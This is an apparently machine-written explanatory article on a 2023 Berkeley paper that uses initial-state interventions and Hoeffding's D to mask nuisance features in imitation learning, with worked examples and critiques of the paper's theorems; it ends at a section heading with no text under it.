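# Somayeh Sojoudi and Samuel Pfrommer on deconfounded imitation learning via initial-state interventions

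## What goes wrong when a controller learns by copying an expert?

A controller that learns by copying an expert can suffer from causal confusion, which means it relies on features that correlate with the expert's actions but do not cause them. Samuel Pfrommer, Yatong Bai, Hyunin Lee and Somayeh Sojoudi of the University of California, Berkeley, addressed this problem in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, which they presented at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control in Singapore in December 2023. They propose choosing the starting state of each expert demonstration, testing which observed features depend on that state, and hiding the others from the controller.

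### Imitation learning and distribution shift

Imitation learning trains a controller to reproduce an expert's behaviour from recorded demonstrations. The expert may be a human driver or another program that already performs the task well. Engineers use it when good behaviour is easier to show than to specify, and when trial and error would be slow or dangerous.

The simplest way to copy an expert is behaviour cloning. A demonstration is a sequence of pairs, each holding an observation o (such as a camera image) and the action a that the expert took. Behaviour cloning trains a policy π (the rule that turns observations into actions, here a neural network) to predict the expert's action from each observation. Training minimises the sum of ℓ(π(o), a) over all recorded pairs, where ℓ penalises wrong predictions.

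The usual check on a predictor, its error on data held back from training, can mislead for a cloned policy because the expert's actions produced the observations in that data too. In use, the policy runs in closed loop, meaning that its own actions determine what it observes next. A car that steers slightly wrong soon faces the road at an angle that no demonstration contains. This difference between the training data and the situations met in use is called distribution shift. Because of it, a low imitation error does not guarantee success in closed loop, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes.

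*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) presents a standard bound on this error from earlier work by Stéphane Ross and others. If the policy errs on a fraction ε of the expert's states and the task lasts T steps, the total error can grow as T²ε, because a single slip can carry the policy into unfamiliar states where it keeps erring until the end. If an expert can label the states that the policy itself reaches, as in the method known as DAgger, the growth falls to the order of Tε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, T²ε is 10 wrong steps and Tε is 0.1.

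### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration of causal confusion. Two networks learn to drive from the same demonstrations. One gets images of the view through the windscreen and of the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded actions well. On the road, the network without the dashboard drives properly, but the other has learned to brake when the brake light is on, so it does not brake for a pedestrian unless it is already braking.

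We can describe the error precisely with a causal graph, a diagram without loops that has one node per variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Pfrommer and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's version, in which each variable is a function of its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and an independent source of randomness. Here a pedestrian in the road causes the driver to brake, and braking causes the light to come on a moment later. The pedestrian is usually still there at that moment, so the driver is still braking. The light is therefore correlated with the driver's braking at that moment, although neither causes the other.

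A common cause that produces such a correlation is called a confounder. In the graph of de Haan and colleagues, the confounder is the previous state and previous action together. The brake light is a nuisance feature, which is an observed feature that correlates with the expert's actions without influencing them.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes. In the graph, this removes the arrows into the variable but keeps the arrows out of it. The experimenter can fix the variable at one value or draw it from a chosen distribution. Suppose a passenger can operate the brake light with a switch. In ordinary recordings, the probability that the driver is braking, given that the light is on, is close to one. If the passenger switches the light on, written do(light = on), the probability of braking does not change from what it was before. A cloned policy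 learns the first probability, but the second is the relevant one in closed loop, because the policy's own actions now control the light and the old correlation no longer holds.

### A small example

The failure can occur without images or a neural network. In a simple example, the state is a single number s that changes according to s(t+1) = s(t) + 0.1a(t). The expert tries to bring the state to zero by choosing the action a(t) = −s(t). The policy receives the state and an indicator of the previous action, which is 0 at the start. A demonstration that starts at s = 1 runs as follows.

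| Step | State | Indicator (previous action) | Expert's action | 0.9 × indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 0.81 | −0.9 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| 4 | 0.729 | −0.81 | −0.729 | −0.729 |

Each action shrinks the state by a tenth, so from the second step on, the rule "0.9 times the previous action" fits the data perfectly. A learner trained on those steps could therefore learn this rule instead of the expert's real one. Held-out demonstrations would not help, because both rules fit them too.

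If the copying rule controls the system from s = 1 with the indicator at 0, its first action is 0.9 × 0 = 0. The state stays at 1 and the indicator stays at 0, so the same thing happens at every later step.

The more a policy relies on the copying rule, the more slowly it corrects its error. A policy that puts weight w on the expert's rule and 1 − w on the copying rule also fits the data perfectly after the first step, but in closed loop, part of its error shrinks only by the factor 1 − w per step. With w = 0.01, the state after 20 steps is still about 0.89, whereas the expert would have reached 0.12.

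A policy trained to copy an expert can learn to repeat its own recent behavior. Wen, Lin and colleagues cloned policies for simulated robots in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) and found that some running robots never started moving from rest, which they call the copycat problem. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, López and colleagues describe an "inertia problem" in simulated traffic. A stopped car in the demonstrations nearly always stays stopped at the next instant, so the cloned policy links low speed with not accelerating and has trouble setting off again. Such habits persist in current systems. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026), Cercola, Luo and colleagues found a driving model whose planned speed follows its own recent speed far more than the obstacle in front of it.

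### The evidence of 2019

De Haan and colleagues prepared two versions of each task to show that extra information could make a cloned policy worse. In the "confounded" version, the policy also received the previous action, either as an additional number in the state or as a digit printed on the game screen. The "original" version replaced the additional number with random noise or left the screen unchanged. Both versions used the same network architecture and demonstrations. The tasks were MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown.

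All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out expert data. In the original version, their rewards approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. In the confounded version, they needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never did. In Pong, the confounded policy predicted the expert's held-out actions better than the other policy but scored lower when it played.

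These experiments show that the effect exists, but the experimenters planted the nuisance feature themselves, and Wen and colleagues point out that it was always the previous action. For evidence from a more natural setting, de Haan and colleagues turned to *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), in which Wang, Devin and colleagues trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The policies saw a front camera image and a computed overhead view, and in some variants the overhead view included the car's own past path.

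With the path, the policy predicted the expert's held-out actions better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989 without it, but it drove much worse. The average distance between takeovers by the game's own driver fell from 268.95 without the path to 144.92 with it (the published table gives no unit), and collisions per 100 metres rose from 3.38 to 6.49. In a second pair of policies, whose overhead view always had north at the top, the one with the path also predicted better and drove worse, with an average distance of 96.70 between takeovers against 235.85 without it.

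De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence that the problem is common in realistic settings. It shows the symptom clearly but is weaker evidence of the cause, because the model received the whole past path at once, including both useful and nuisance information. Wang and colleagues themselves blamed behaviour cloning's tendency to overfit to the expert's data distribution.

### Searching for the right features

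If the observation consists of n separate features, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of features that influence the expert. Training a separate policy for each set is infeasible even at moderate n, so De Haan and colleagues trained one network to cover all of them. At each training step, they drew a random list G of n zeros and ones, multiplied each feature by its entry in G to remove those marked zero, and gave the network both the result and G. After training, setting G to a particular list gives the policy that uses only the features marked one.

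The second stage can look for the best list in two ways, one of which is to ask the expert. The learner runs a mixture of its policies, picks the states where they disagree most, asks what the expert would do there, and favours the lists whose policies agree with the answers. This method needs far fewer questions than DAgger, which took hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. But it still needs an expert who can answer on demand about situations that the learner's bad policies have brought about.

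The other way is to run the candidate policies and record the total reward of each episode. This needs no further help from the expert, but someone must be able to score the performance, and the machine must act on policies that may be badly wrong. That is easy in a simulator but could be dangerous on a public road. To avoid trying all 2ⁿ lists, the search fits a linear score with one weight per feature and samples promising lists from it.

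Episode rewards worked better overall than expert queries, which were ineffective on the Atari games. With episode rewards, the search found the true causes on MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes, and on Pong and UpNDown it recovered the performance of policies trained without the planted digit. Both modes also assume a disentangled representation, in which each number tracks one independent factor of the scene. When the experimenters mixed the three inputs of MountainCar, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with episode rewards and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

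A standard test on the recorded data can fail to identify the causes of the expert's actions. De Haan and colleagues tested whether each input still carried information about the expert's action once the previous state and action were known. On MountainCar, all three inputs shared between 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with the action, but less than 0.03 bits once the past was taken into account, so even the true causes looked irrelevant. The small example shows why, since the previous state determines the present one exactly and the present state therefore adds no new information. The test relies on faithfulness, the assumption that every causal connection in the graph shows up as a statistical dependence in the data, and deterministic motion violates this assumption.

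### Weakening a feature instead of removing it

Park, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, wanted a method that needs neither an expert available to consult nor trial runs. Their system first learns to label the regions of an image with a fixed set of codes, so that regions showing similar objects tend to share a code. During training it then drops each code at random with probability one half, which removes every region with that code at once. In Pong, for example, a policy cannot rely entirely on the score display if the display is missing half the time.

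Over 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, the method's average score was 105.6% of the human level, compared with 73.2% for plain cloning. But the method doesn't try to identify which objects are causes, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, and when the policy is used it sees everything again, including nuisance features. Pfrommer and colleagues object that the method weakens the policy's attention to a nuisance feature but doesn't eliminate it. The objection has some merit in a closed loop, where the small example shows that a blended rule can match the data exactly and still recover very slowly.

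### Observed features and hidden confounders

The cases so far concern features that the learner can observe but should ignore. A different problem arises when something the learner cannot observe affects the demonstrations. A human driver may slow down on hearing a horn, for example, while the learner has only a camera. Hiding inputs does not help in this case, because the learner already has too little information.

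Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, distinguish two forms of this second problem, using the example of airline tickets. In the first, the staff who set profit margins know about seasonal demand that the data omit. In the second, fluctuating operating costs affect the recorded prices, but neither the staff nor the learner sees those costs at the time. Work on hidden confounders usually relies on strong assumptions for its guarantees. Shao and colleagues assume that the unseen noise adds to the action and that its influence ends after a known number of steps, while *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) assumes that the causal graph is known.

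Pfrommer and colleagues address only observed nuisance features. They use the term "observed confounders" in their abstract, which can mislead because the brake light is not a common cause of anything in the example. They want to hide the correlated feature.

### Is it really a causal problem?

Spencer and colleagues think the causal diagnosis is mistaken. In the graph of de Haan and colleagues, the supposed confounder consists of the previous state and action, and the demonstrations record both. Behaviour cloning converges on the expert's policy if the data are unlimited, include every relevant variable and cover every situation. If it fails in practice, they argue, there are too few data or the network cannot represent the expert's policy. The remaining error does the most harm where the policy relies on a feature, such as its own last action, that predicts well in the recordings but feeds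 the policy's errors back into its inputs when it runs. The result is covariate shift, which is distribution shift in the policy's inputs.

They support this with experiments in which plain cloning did well. From 25 demonstrations, it scored 500 out of 500 on CartPole (a pole-balancing task), −107.8 on MountainCar against the expert's −99.6, and 3,258 on Hopper against the expert's 3,554. They also repeated experiments in which de Haan and colleagues, among others, had found cloning weak, and report reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different networks. These results count against the 2019 benchmarks as proof of an unavoidable failure, but cast less doubt on the phenomenon itself, because Spencer and colleagues consider such benchmarks too easy and accept that self-driving cars come to rely on their own past actions.

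The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In the small example, every recorded pair of state and indicator after the first step lies on a single line. More demonstrations only add points to that line, so the data never cover every situation, as the guarantee for cloning requires. If someone jolted the system at random during the demonstrations, the pairs would no longer all lie on the line, and plain cloning would find a(t) = −s(t) without any causal reasoning. Both accounts predict that the copying rule breaks down once the policy leaves the line. Spencer and colleagues also grant that a truly hidden confounder would cause poor performance even with infinite data.

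Researchers disagree about the remedy. Spencer and colleagues would keep all the features, use a simulator to find out which states the learner visits, and give more weight to the demonstration steps that resemble those states. This can work only if the expert sometimes visits every state that the learner reaches. De Haan and colleagues, and later Pfrommer and colleagues, remove features instead. This is also risky, because a policy sometimes needs its past actions, for example to keep its control smooth, and hiding a feature that the expert uses would make the copy worse.

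## How does choosing the starting state reveal which features the expert ignores?

Pfrommer and colleagues wanted to find nuisance features and hide them completely without asking the expert further questions, using the expert's reward function or knowing the causal graph in advance. Their method requires the experimenter to choose the state in which each demonstration starts. The state is the short list of numbers that governs how the system moves, such as the position and speed of a cart. Experimenters can usually set the state at the start of a run, but setting it partway through would be unrealistic for most real systems. The method also requires records of the true state alongside the images and the expert's actions, although the test itself uses only the starting values.

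### From the state to the expert's action

An expert who ignores irrelevant information reacts to a feature only because it carries information about the state. For example, a driver brakes for a pedestrian because the size of the pedestrian's shape in the windscreen indicates how far away they are. The causal graph then contains a chain of arrows from a state variable (the distance) to a feature (the size of the shape) to an action (braking). The state variable should therefore be statistically dependent on both the feature and the action, meaning that knowing its value changes the probabilities of the other two.

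The method applies this reasoning in reverse. If no state variable is dependent on both the feature and the expert's subsequent actions, the expert cannot be using the feature, so the policy can leave it out. This check needs only recorded data. Testing the feature's influence directly would require changing the feature itself, as with the switch on the brake light, and that is rarely practical.

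Let s_i(t) be state variable i at step t, o_j(t) feature j at the same step, and a_k(t′) component k of the expert's action at step t or later. Feature j is a potential cause of the action if at least one state variable i meets both of these conditions:

- s_i(t) and o_j(t) are dependent;
- s_i(t) and a_k(t′) are dependent.

The mask lists the features to hide. It includes feature j if o_j(1) is not a potential cause of a_k(t′) for any action component k at any step t′ from 1 to H. The reaction horizon H is the number of steps within which the expert is assumed to respond to a feature.

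A single state variable has to meet both conditions. Suppose the time of day affects the brightness of the image but not the braking, while the pedestrian's distance affects the braking but not the brightness. Neither variable is then related to both brightness and braking, so the rule hides brightness. This works only if the experimenter draws the time and the distance independently. If every night-time run began close to a pedestrian, the time of day would predict braking and the rule would keep brightness.

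A potential cause may not actually affect the expert's actions. For example, roadside trees shift in the image as the car moves, and the car's position also affects when the driver brakes, so the rule keeps the trees even if the driver never looks at them. The test can only rule out features with no such link to the state, and these may be a small part of what the expert ignores.

### Why the test uses the first time step

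At later steps, almost every feature passes the test, including the brake light, because nearly all the variables are linked by common causes in earlier steps. For example, how hard the driver braked at step 9 affects both the car's speed and the brake light at step 10, so the two are dependent.

At the first step, the only possible common cause of the state and the features is W, Pfrommer and colleagues' term for a random "seed" that represents everything uncontrolled about how a run begins. If the recording starts in the middle of a drive, for example, earlier braking has already affected both the speed and the light. Drawing the starting state from a chosen distribution stops W from affecting the state. If the experimenter also draws the state variables independently of one another, any dependence between a state variable and a feature at step 1 must come from the state's influence on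 the feature. W may still switch the light on or off at random, but this doesn't make the light depend on the state.

The starting states have to vary, because if every run began in the same state, that state would be independent of everything else and the rule would hide every feature, including the pedestrian. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore require a starting distribution with positive density everywhere in the state space, such as a uniform one. They also assume that the causal graph is the same at every step, so a mask computed at the first step works for the whole run.

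### Measuring dependence

Ordinary correlation can miss a nonlinear relation, such as one where the action is large at both extremes of a state variable. Pfrommer and colleagues instead use Hoeffding's D, a statistic Wassily Hoeffding introduced in 1948. On their scale it runs from −0.5 to 1, and values above zero indicate dependence.

Each test takes only one pair of values from each demonstration, such as the second state variable at step 1 and the action at step 3, so a thousand demonstrations give a thousand independent pairs. Several pairs from the same demonstration would not be independent, because earlier steps affect later ones.

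Let F(x, y) be the probability that the first quantity is at most x and the second at most y. If the quantities are independent, F(x, y) equals the product of the two separate probabilities, F_X(x)F_Y(y). D is the average of the squared difference, (F(x, y) − F_X(x)F_Y(y))², over the joint distribution. It is zero under independence and positive for any dependent pair that has a joint density.

If one quantity always rises with the other, a point with a fraction u of the distribution below it has F = u and F_XF_Y = u². D then takes its largest possible value, 1/30, which is the average of (u − u²)² for u between 0 and 1. The scale that Pfrommer and colleagues use matches D multiplied by 30.

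Even-Zohar (2020), in *independence*, also describes how to estimate D from groups of five points. On the scale that ends at 1, a group scores as follows:

- If one point is the middle one in both coordinates and the other four lie two and two in opposite quadrants around it, the score is 1.
- If one point is the middle one in both coordinates and each quadrant around it holds one point, the score is −0.5.
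- If no point is the middle one in both coordinates, the score is 0.

The estimate is the average score over all possible groups of five. Under independence, the arrangement that scores −0.5 is twice as common as the one that scores 1, so the expected average is zero. The estimate depends only on the order of the values, so changing the units of measurement does not affect it.

### The small example again

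In the earlier example, the expert chose a(t) = −s(t) and the policy also received an indicator of the previous action. No previous action exists at step 1, so the indicator started at 0. Here it starts at a random value, as in the experiments of Pfrommer and colleagues. Five demonstrations might run as follows.

| State, step 1 | Indicator, step 1 | Action, step 1 | State, step 2 | Indicator, step 2 |
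|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.81 | 0.9 |
| −0.4 | −0.7 | 0.4 | −0.36 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.09 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.45 | −0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.72 | −0.8 |

At step 1, the state and the action always move in opposite directions, so they score 1. The state feature is identical to the state variable, so that pair also scores 1 and the rule keeps the feature. The state and the indicator score −0.5, because the third demonstration has the middle value of both and one of the other demonstrations falls in each quadrant around it. With many demonstrations, this score would settle near zero. No state variable is dependent on the indicator, so the rule hides the indicator. A policy cloned from the state alone can no longer learn "0.9 times the previous action" and has to learn a(t) = −s(t).

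At step 2, the indicator equals −s(1) and the state equals 0.9s(1). This pair scores 1, and so does the pair of state and action at that step. The same test would therefore keep the indicator, the feature that ruins the cloned policy.

### The threshold and the cost

Even when two quantities are independent, the estimate of D from a finite sample is often slightly above zero. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore treat a pair as dependent only if D exceeds a small threshold γ, which they set at 0.001 for CartPole, the pole-balancing task. A large-sample formula that Even-Zohar gives implies that chance values of D, on the scale from −0.5 to 1, have a standard deviation of about 0.47/N for N demonstrations. For the 1,000 demonstrations used in CartPole, this is 0.00047, so the threshold is about two standard deviations above zero. A few independent pairs in a hundred will still exceed it, but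 the only effect of such an error is that a useless feature may be kept.

Pfrommer and colleagues introduced the threshold γ for another reason. Real encodings are imperfect and leave traces of the state in a nuisance feature. A higher γ allows for more of this leakage but also makes the rule more likely to hide a feature the expert uses if that feature depends only weakly on the state.

The method needs few tests. CartPole has four state variables (the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole), one action (the force on the cart) and, in this experiment, three features and three steps (H = 3). Each state variable needs one test against each feature and one against the action at each step, which makes 4 × (3 + 3) = 24 tests. The published Algorithm 1 would run up to 72 if followed literally, because it repeats tests for different combinations of feature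 and step, but storing the results avoids the repeats.

In general, each state variable requires one test per feature and H tests per action component. Each test takes time proportional to N log N, or milliseconds for a thousand demonstrations. CartPole would need only 412 tests even if H covered all 100 steps of a run. The number of tests grows linearly with the number of features, whereas de Haan and colleagues had to search among 2ⁿ sets of them.

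### From images to features

The small example gave the policy two clean numbers, but a camera supplies thousands of pixels. The full method therefore has four steps:

1. Run the system with random actions and train a β-VAE (beta variational autoencoder) on the images.
2. Collect expert demonstrations from starting states spread over the whole state space.
3. Use the β-VAE to turn the images into features, and compute the mask.
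4. Clone the expert from images that the β-VAE has rebuilt with the masked features set to zero.

A β-VAE consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a few numbers, and the decoder produces an approximation of the image from them. For each number, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread, and the decoder receives a random draw from the distribution they define. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus β times a penalty, which is zero if every number has mean 0 and spread 1 whatever the image shows, in which case the numbers carry no information about the image. The penalty therefore limits how much information the numbers carry, and a larger β limits it more.

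With a high β, the encoder keeps what most improves the reconstruction. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, trained two such networks on images of a blob that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. With β = 1, the encoder spread the two coordinates over four numbers. With β = 150, it used two, and small changes in either moved the blob slightly. This is close to a disentangled representation, which has one number per factor. However, a high β usually makes the reconstruction less faithful.

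Burgess and colleagues suggest that the factors separate because they contribute unequally to the reconstruction. In images of simple white shapes, a slight error in position makes more pixels wrong than a slight error in rotation, so the encoder needs to represent position more precisely. It can adjust the noise of each number separately, so giving each factor its own number is efficient.

The masking rule requires the brake light and the pedestrian's distance to be represented by separate numbers. If one number mixed them, that number would depend on the state, so the rule would keep the light along with the distance. Hiding the number would remove the distance as well as the light.

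The separation is not guaranteed in general. Locatello and others showed in 2019 that, without further assumptions, infinitely many encodings fit the same images equally well. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) recall this result and prove that, under some technical conditions, the true factors can be recovered if each one changes the image in a direction perpendicular to the changes made by the others and all combinations of factor values can occur.

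These conditions suggest why the method could work on CartPole. The nuisance feature there is a coloured square in the corner of the image that shows the previous action, and it affects different pixels from the cart and pole. Random actions also help because they produce many combinations of colour and pole angle, whereas if the expert were acting, the colour would closely follow the state. Cart position and pole angle both change the pole's pixels, and the encoder did mix them across two features in the experiment. This does not harm the mask, because the expert uses both.

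*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) presents another method, which learns the causal structure inside the policy without disentanglement. The method's image encoder produces 512 × 15 × 20 = 153,600 numbers, far too many for it to try every possible causal graph.

In the last step of Pfrommer and colleagues' method, the β-VAE stays fixed. It encodes each image, sets the masked features to zero and decodes the result. Zero is the centre of the range that the penalty favours, so ideally the decoder draws the square in the same colour whatever the previous action was. The policy network learns from these rebuilt images by ordinary behaviour cloning and can take several recent ones at once to estimate speed. The same filter applies when the policy runs, and the true state is no longer needed.

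### Why this is not instrumental-variable regression

The method resembles instrumental-variable regression, a technique from econometrics for measuring the effect of X on Y when a hidden confounder affects both. It uses a third variable Z, the instrument, which must be independent of the confounder, be related to X, and affect Y only through X. If the relations are linear and the variables have mean zero, the effect is the average of ZY divided by the average of ZX.

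*Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) applied the technique to imitation learning. In one example, a pilot flies a small drone in a persistent wind. The wind pushes the drone off course and also alters the recorded headings, so a cloned policy may learn to swerve. Swamy and colleagues use an earlier state as the instrument, because the current disturbance cannot have affected it. Shao and colleagues use the whole history up to some earlier step in the same way. The longer the disturbance lasts, the further back the instrument must be, and the less well it predicts the current state.

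In Pfrommer and colleagues' method, the starting state seems to correspond to Z, the feature to X, and the action to Y. But the starting state usually affects the action through several features at once, which violates the condition that Z affects Y only through X.

Suppose the policy receives two displays, one showing s and the other 2s, and the expert looks only at the first and takes the action −s. Using s as an instrument for the second display gives an estimated effect of −0.5, the average of s × (−s) divided by the average of s × 2s. This would mean that the expert responds to a display it never uses. The potential-cause test, by contrast, keeps both displays and does not estimate the effect of either.

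## What do the theorems guarantee, and what must be assumed?

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that their masking rule is conservative, meaning it never hides a feature the expert uses, though it may keep useless ones. They also prove that choosing the starting state never makes the mask worse and sometimes makes it better. Both results are for unlimited demonstrations and depend on four numbered assumptions plus faithfulness.

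### The four assumptions

Assumption 1 is that the causal graph stays the same over time. If a driver's braking depends on the pedestrian's shape at step 40, it must also depend on that shape at step 1. The graph records only whether an influence exists, so a driver may ignore a parking sensor on the open road and obey it near a wall, as long as some demonstrations start near a wall. A driver who starts using the sensor only ten minutes into every trip would violate the assumption.

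Assumption 2 is that the expert uses only features that derive from the current state. In Reacher, one of the two simulated tasks, an arm with two joints reaches for a target. The state includes the target's position to satisfy this assumption. If it didn't, the target's image would depend on no state variable, and the rule would hide the target. An expert who uses its previous action to keep its control smooth also breaks the assumption, unless the state includes that action.

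Assumption 3 says that if a feature affects any later action, it must affect at least one within the reaction horizon of H steps, counting the current step. With H = 3, a driver who sees a speed-limit sign at step 1 must respond by step 3. Setting H to the full length of the run guarantees that the assumption holds. However, a long horizon can make the rule keep more useless features, because a state variable that the expert ignores at first may affect later actions by changing how the system moves.

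Assumption 4 requires smooth probability distributions. Whatever variables an experimenter fixes, the others must have a bounded joint density, and their distribution must change continuously with the fixed values. A driver whose braking force varies slightly at random around the intended force can meet this condition, because no exact force has a positive probability and moving the pedestrian by a centimetre hardly changes the distribution. A driver who always brakes with one of two exact forces does not meet it.

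### Faithfulness

Faithfulness implies that two variables are dependent whenever they are connected by a path on which no two arrows meet head to head. Examples are the chain from the pedestrian's distance to the shape in the windscreen to the braking, and the fork from a common cause to its two effects.

The assumption fails when influences cancel. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) gives an example with random noise in Y and Z. Each unit of X raises Y by α, each unit of Y raises Z by β, and each unit of X also directly lowers Z by αβ. The two effects of X on Z cancel, so X and Z are independent even though X influences Z both directly and through Y.

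A pilot who compares two airspeed readings could produce the same pattern. Suppose each reading is the true speed plus its own random error, and the pilot acts only on the difference between the two readings. The true speed cancels out, so it is independent of the pilot's action. The masking rule would then hide both readings, even though they are the only information the pilot uses.

### Theorem 1: the rule keeps what the expert uses

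Theorem 1 guarantees that if the starting distribution has positive density everywhere, the rule almost surely keeps any feature that influences one of the expert's actions as the number of demonstrations grows without limit. The proof treats the random seed W as uniform between a and b, and the result holds for almost every choice of a and b.

The proof first moves the influence to step 1, which Assumptions 1 and 3 allow. Assumption 2 then guarantees a state variable that affects the feature. The proof must still show that this variable is dependent on both the feature and the action. For any fixed value of the seed, faithfulness implies that two values of the state variable give the feature different distributions. But the experimenter does not see the seed, so the data contain only an average over its values, in which these differences might cancel.

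This could happen with a dial that has a random offset. Suppose the state s lies between 0 and 1, and the dial shows the fractional part of s + w, where w is the offset. For any fixed offset, the reading changes with s. But if the offset is uniform between 0 and 1, every reading is equally likely whatever s is, so the reading no longer depends on s. If the offset is uniform between 0 and 1.1, the dependence returns, because offsets between 1 and 1.1 repeat the readings given by offsets between 0 and 0.1, making those readings twice as likely as the rest.

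With a = 0, the cancellation in this example occurs only at b = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The proof shows that such values are always isolated. Let h(w) be the difference between the feature's two distributions at seed w. The total difference is proportional to the integral of h(w) from a to b. If this integral is zero, extending the range from b to b + δ adds about δ × h(b), which is nonzero for at least one pair of state values, so the cancellation ends. Isolated points have measure zero, so a value of b drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being one. The same argument works for every a, so the pairs (a, b) that produce cancellation have zero area. Hoeffding's test should then detect the dependence, given enough data.

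The published text contains two slips that do not affect this argument. The statement of Theorem 1 concludes that the masking condition is "true", which would mean the rule hides the feature, but the proof correctly concludes that it is "false". A supporting lemma also refers to a finite collection of intervals where it needs a countable one.

### Redrawing every state variable at once

A more serious gap is that the proof changes one state variable and lets the seed determine the others, while the algorithm redraws all of them. Redrawing them all can create a cancellation that the argument about W does not cover.

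Consider an arm with two joints, where the second angle is measured from the first link. The direction of the outer link is the sum of the two angles. If the experimenter draws both angles independently and uniformly around the full circle, every direction of the outer link is equally likely given either angle alone. The direction is therefore independent of each angle separately, although the two together determine it. If a feature shows only this direction, the rule hides it, even if the expert uses it to choose actions.

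With a little noise added to smooth the distributions, this is a counterexample to Theorem 1 as stated. Changing the range of W does not help, because W no longer affects either angle. The experimenter could avoid the problem by drawing the angles from an uneven distribution, or by testing the feature against both angles jointly.

### Theorem 2 and Proposition 3: what the intervention adds

Theorem 2 shows that if the rule correctly hides a feature when starting states arise naturally, it also does so when the experimenter chooses them. When the rule hides a feature under natural starts, each state variable is independent of the feature or of the action in question. By faithfulness, the graph then has no path that could make that pair dependent. An intervention only removes arrows from the graph, so it cannot create such a path.

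This argument appears to need the experimenter to draw the starting values independently of one another, but the theorem requires only that their density be positive everywhere. In the earlier brightness example, the rule hides brightness if the time of day and the pedestrian's distance are independent in natural driving. But if the experimenter starts most night-time runs close to a pedestrian, the rule keeps brightness. The intervention then makes the mask worse by introducing a dependence that the graph does not show.

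Drawing values uniformly avoids the problem only when each variable's range does not depend on the others. In Reacher, the target is a random point in the disc that the arm can reach. A target at the far right cannot also be near the top, so its two coordinates are dependent. This dependence does little harm because the expert needs both coordinates.

Proposition 3 describes a case in which the rule hides a nuisance feature only with the intervention. At step 1, the feature depends only on W, which also affects a state variable that influences the expert's actions. Without the intervention, the rule keeps the feature because W makes it statistically dependent on the state.

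The small example fits this description if each recording starts one step into a run. If W is the state at the unrecorded step, the expert takes the action −W, so when the recording starts, the indicator of the previous action shows −W and the state is 0.9W. In the last column of this table, the experimenter redraws the state but leaves the indicator unchanged.

| W | Indicator | State without intervention | State with intervention |
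|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.72 | 0.7 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.45 | −0.6 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.36 | −0.3 |
| 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 |

Without the intervention, the state falls whenever the indicator rises, so the two score 1 on Hoeffding's scale in these five runs. The expert's action is the negative of the state, which also gives a score of 1, and the rule keeps the indicator. With the intervention, the state and the indicator score −0.5, and the rule hides the indicator.

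### The threshold

The proofs assume that Hoeffding's test eventually gives the right answer for every pair of variables. But the algorithm compares the estimate of D with a fixed positive threshold γ. As demonstrations accumulate, the estimate approaches the true value of D, so the algorithm will still classify a dependent pair as independent if the pair's true D is below γ.

This can matter for features the expert needs only in emergencies. Suppose a driver's braking is unrelated to the distance from a wall, except that the driver always brakes harder from the nearest 1% of starting positions than from any others. D is then about 0.0003 on the scale from −0.5 to 1. With the CartPole threshold of 0.001, the rule would hide the parking sensor.

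A threshold of zero would cause the opposite error, because useless features would continue to pass as N grows. For independent variables, the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but the limit distribution that Even-Zohar gives is centred on zero, so the chance of a positive estimate does not vanish. Theorem 2 and Proposition 3 require it to vanish. A threshold that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N would avoid both errors, because it would eventually fall below any true dependence while staying above the noise.

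### Exact simulators and experts

Assumption 4 excludes the small example. If the expert's action is exactly −s, setting s = 0.5 puts all the probability on −0.5, so the action has no density. Pfrommer and colleagues also describe the next state as "strictly a function" of the current state and action, which conflicts with Assumption 4 in the same way if read literally. Limits on the action cause a similar problem if the expert applies exactly the maximum force from a range of starting states.

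The test can still work in such cases, since D is at its maximum when one variable always rises, or always falls, as the other rises. But without a joint density, D can be zero even for dependent variables. In one of Even-Zohar's examples, D is zero although the second number equals the first modulo 0.5 in two thirds of cases. Later variants of the test detect every dependence between continuous variables, and Even-Zohar's algorithms compute them in time that grows no faster than for Hoeffding's version. Pfrommer and colleagues leave these variants to future work. Using them would fix the test, but part of the proof would still need smooth distributions.

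### The dispute over faithfulness

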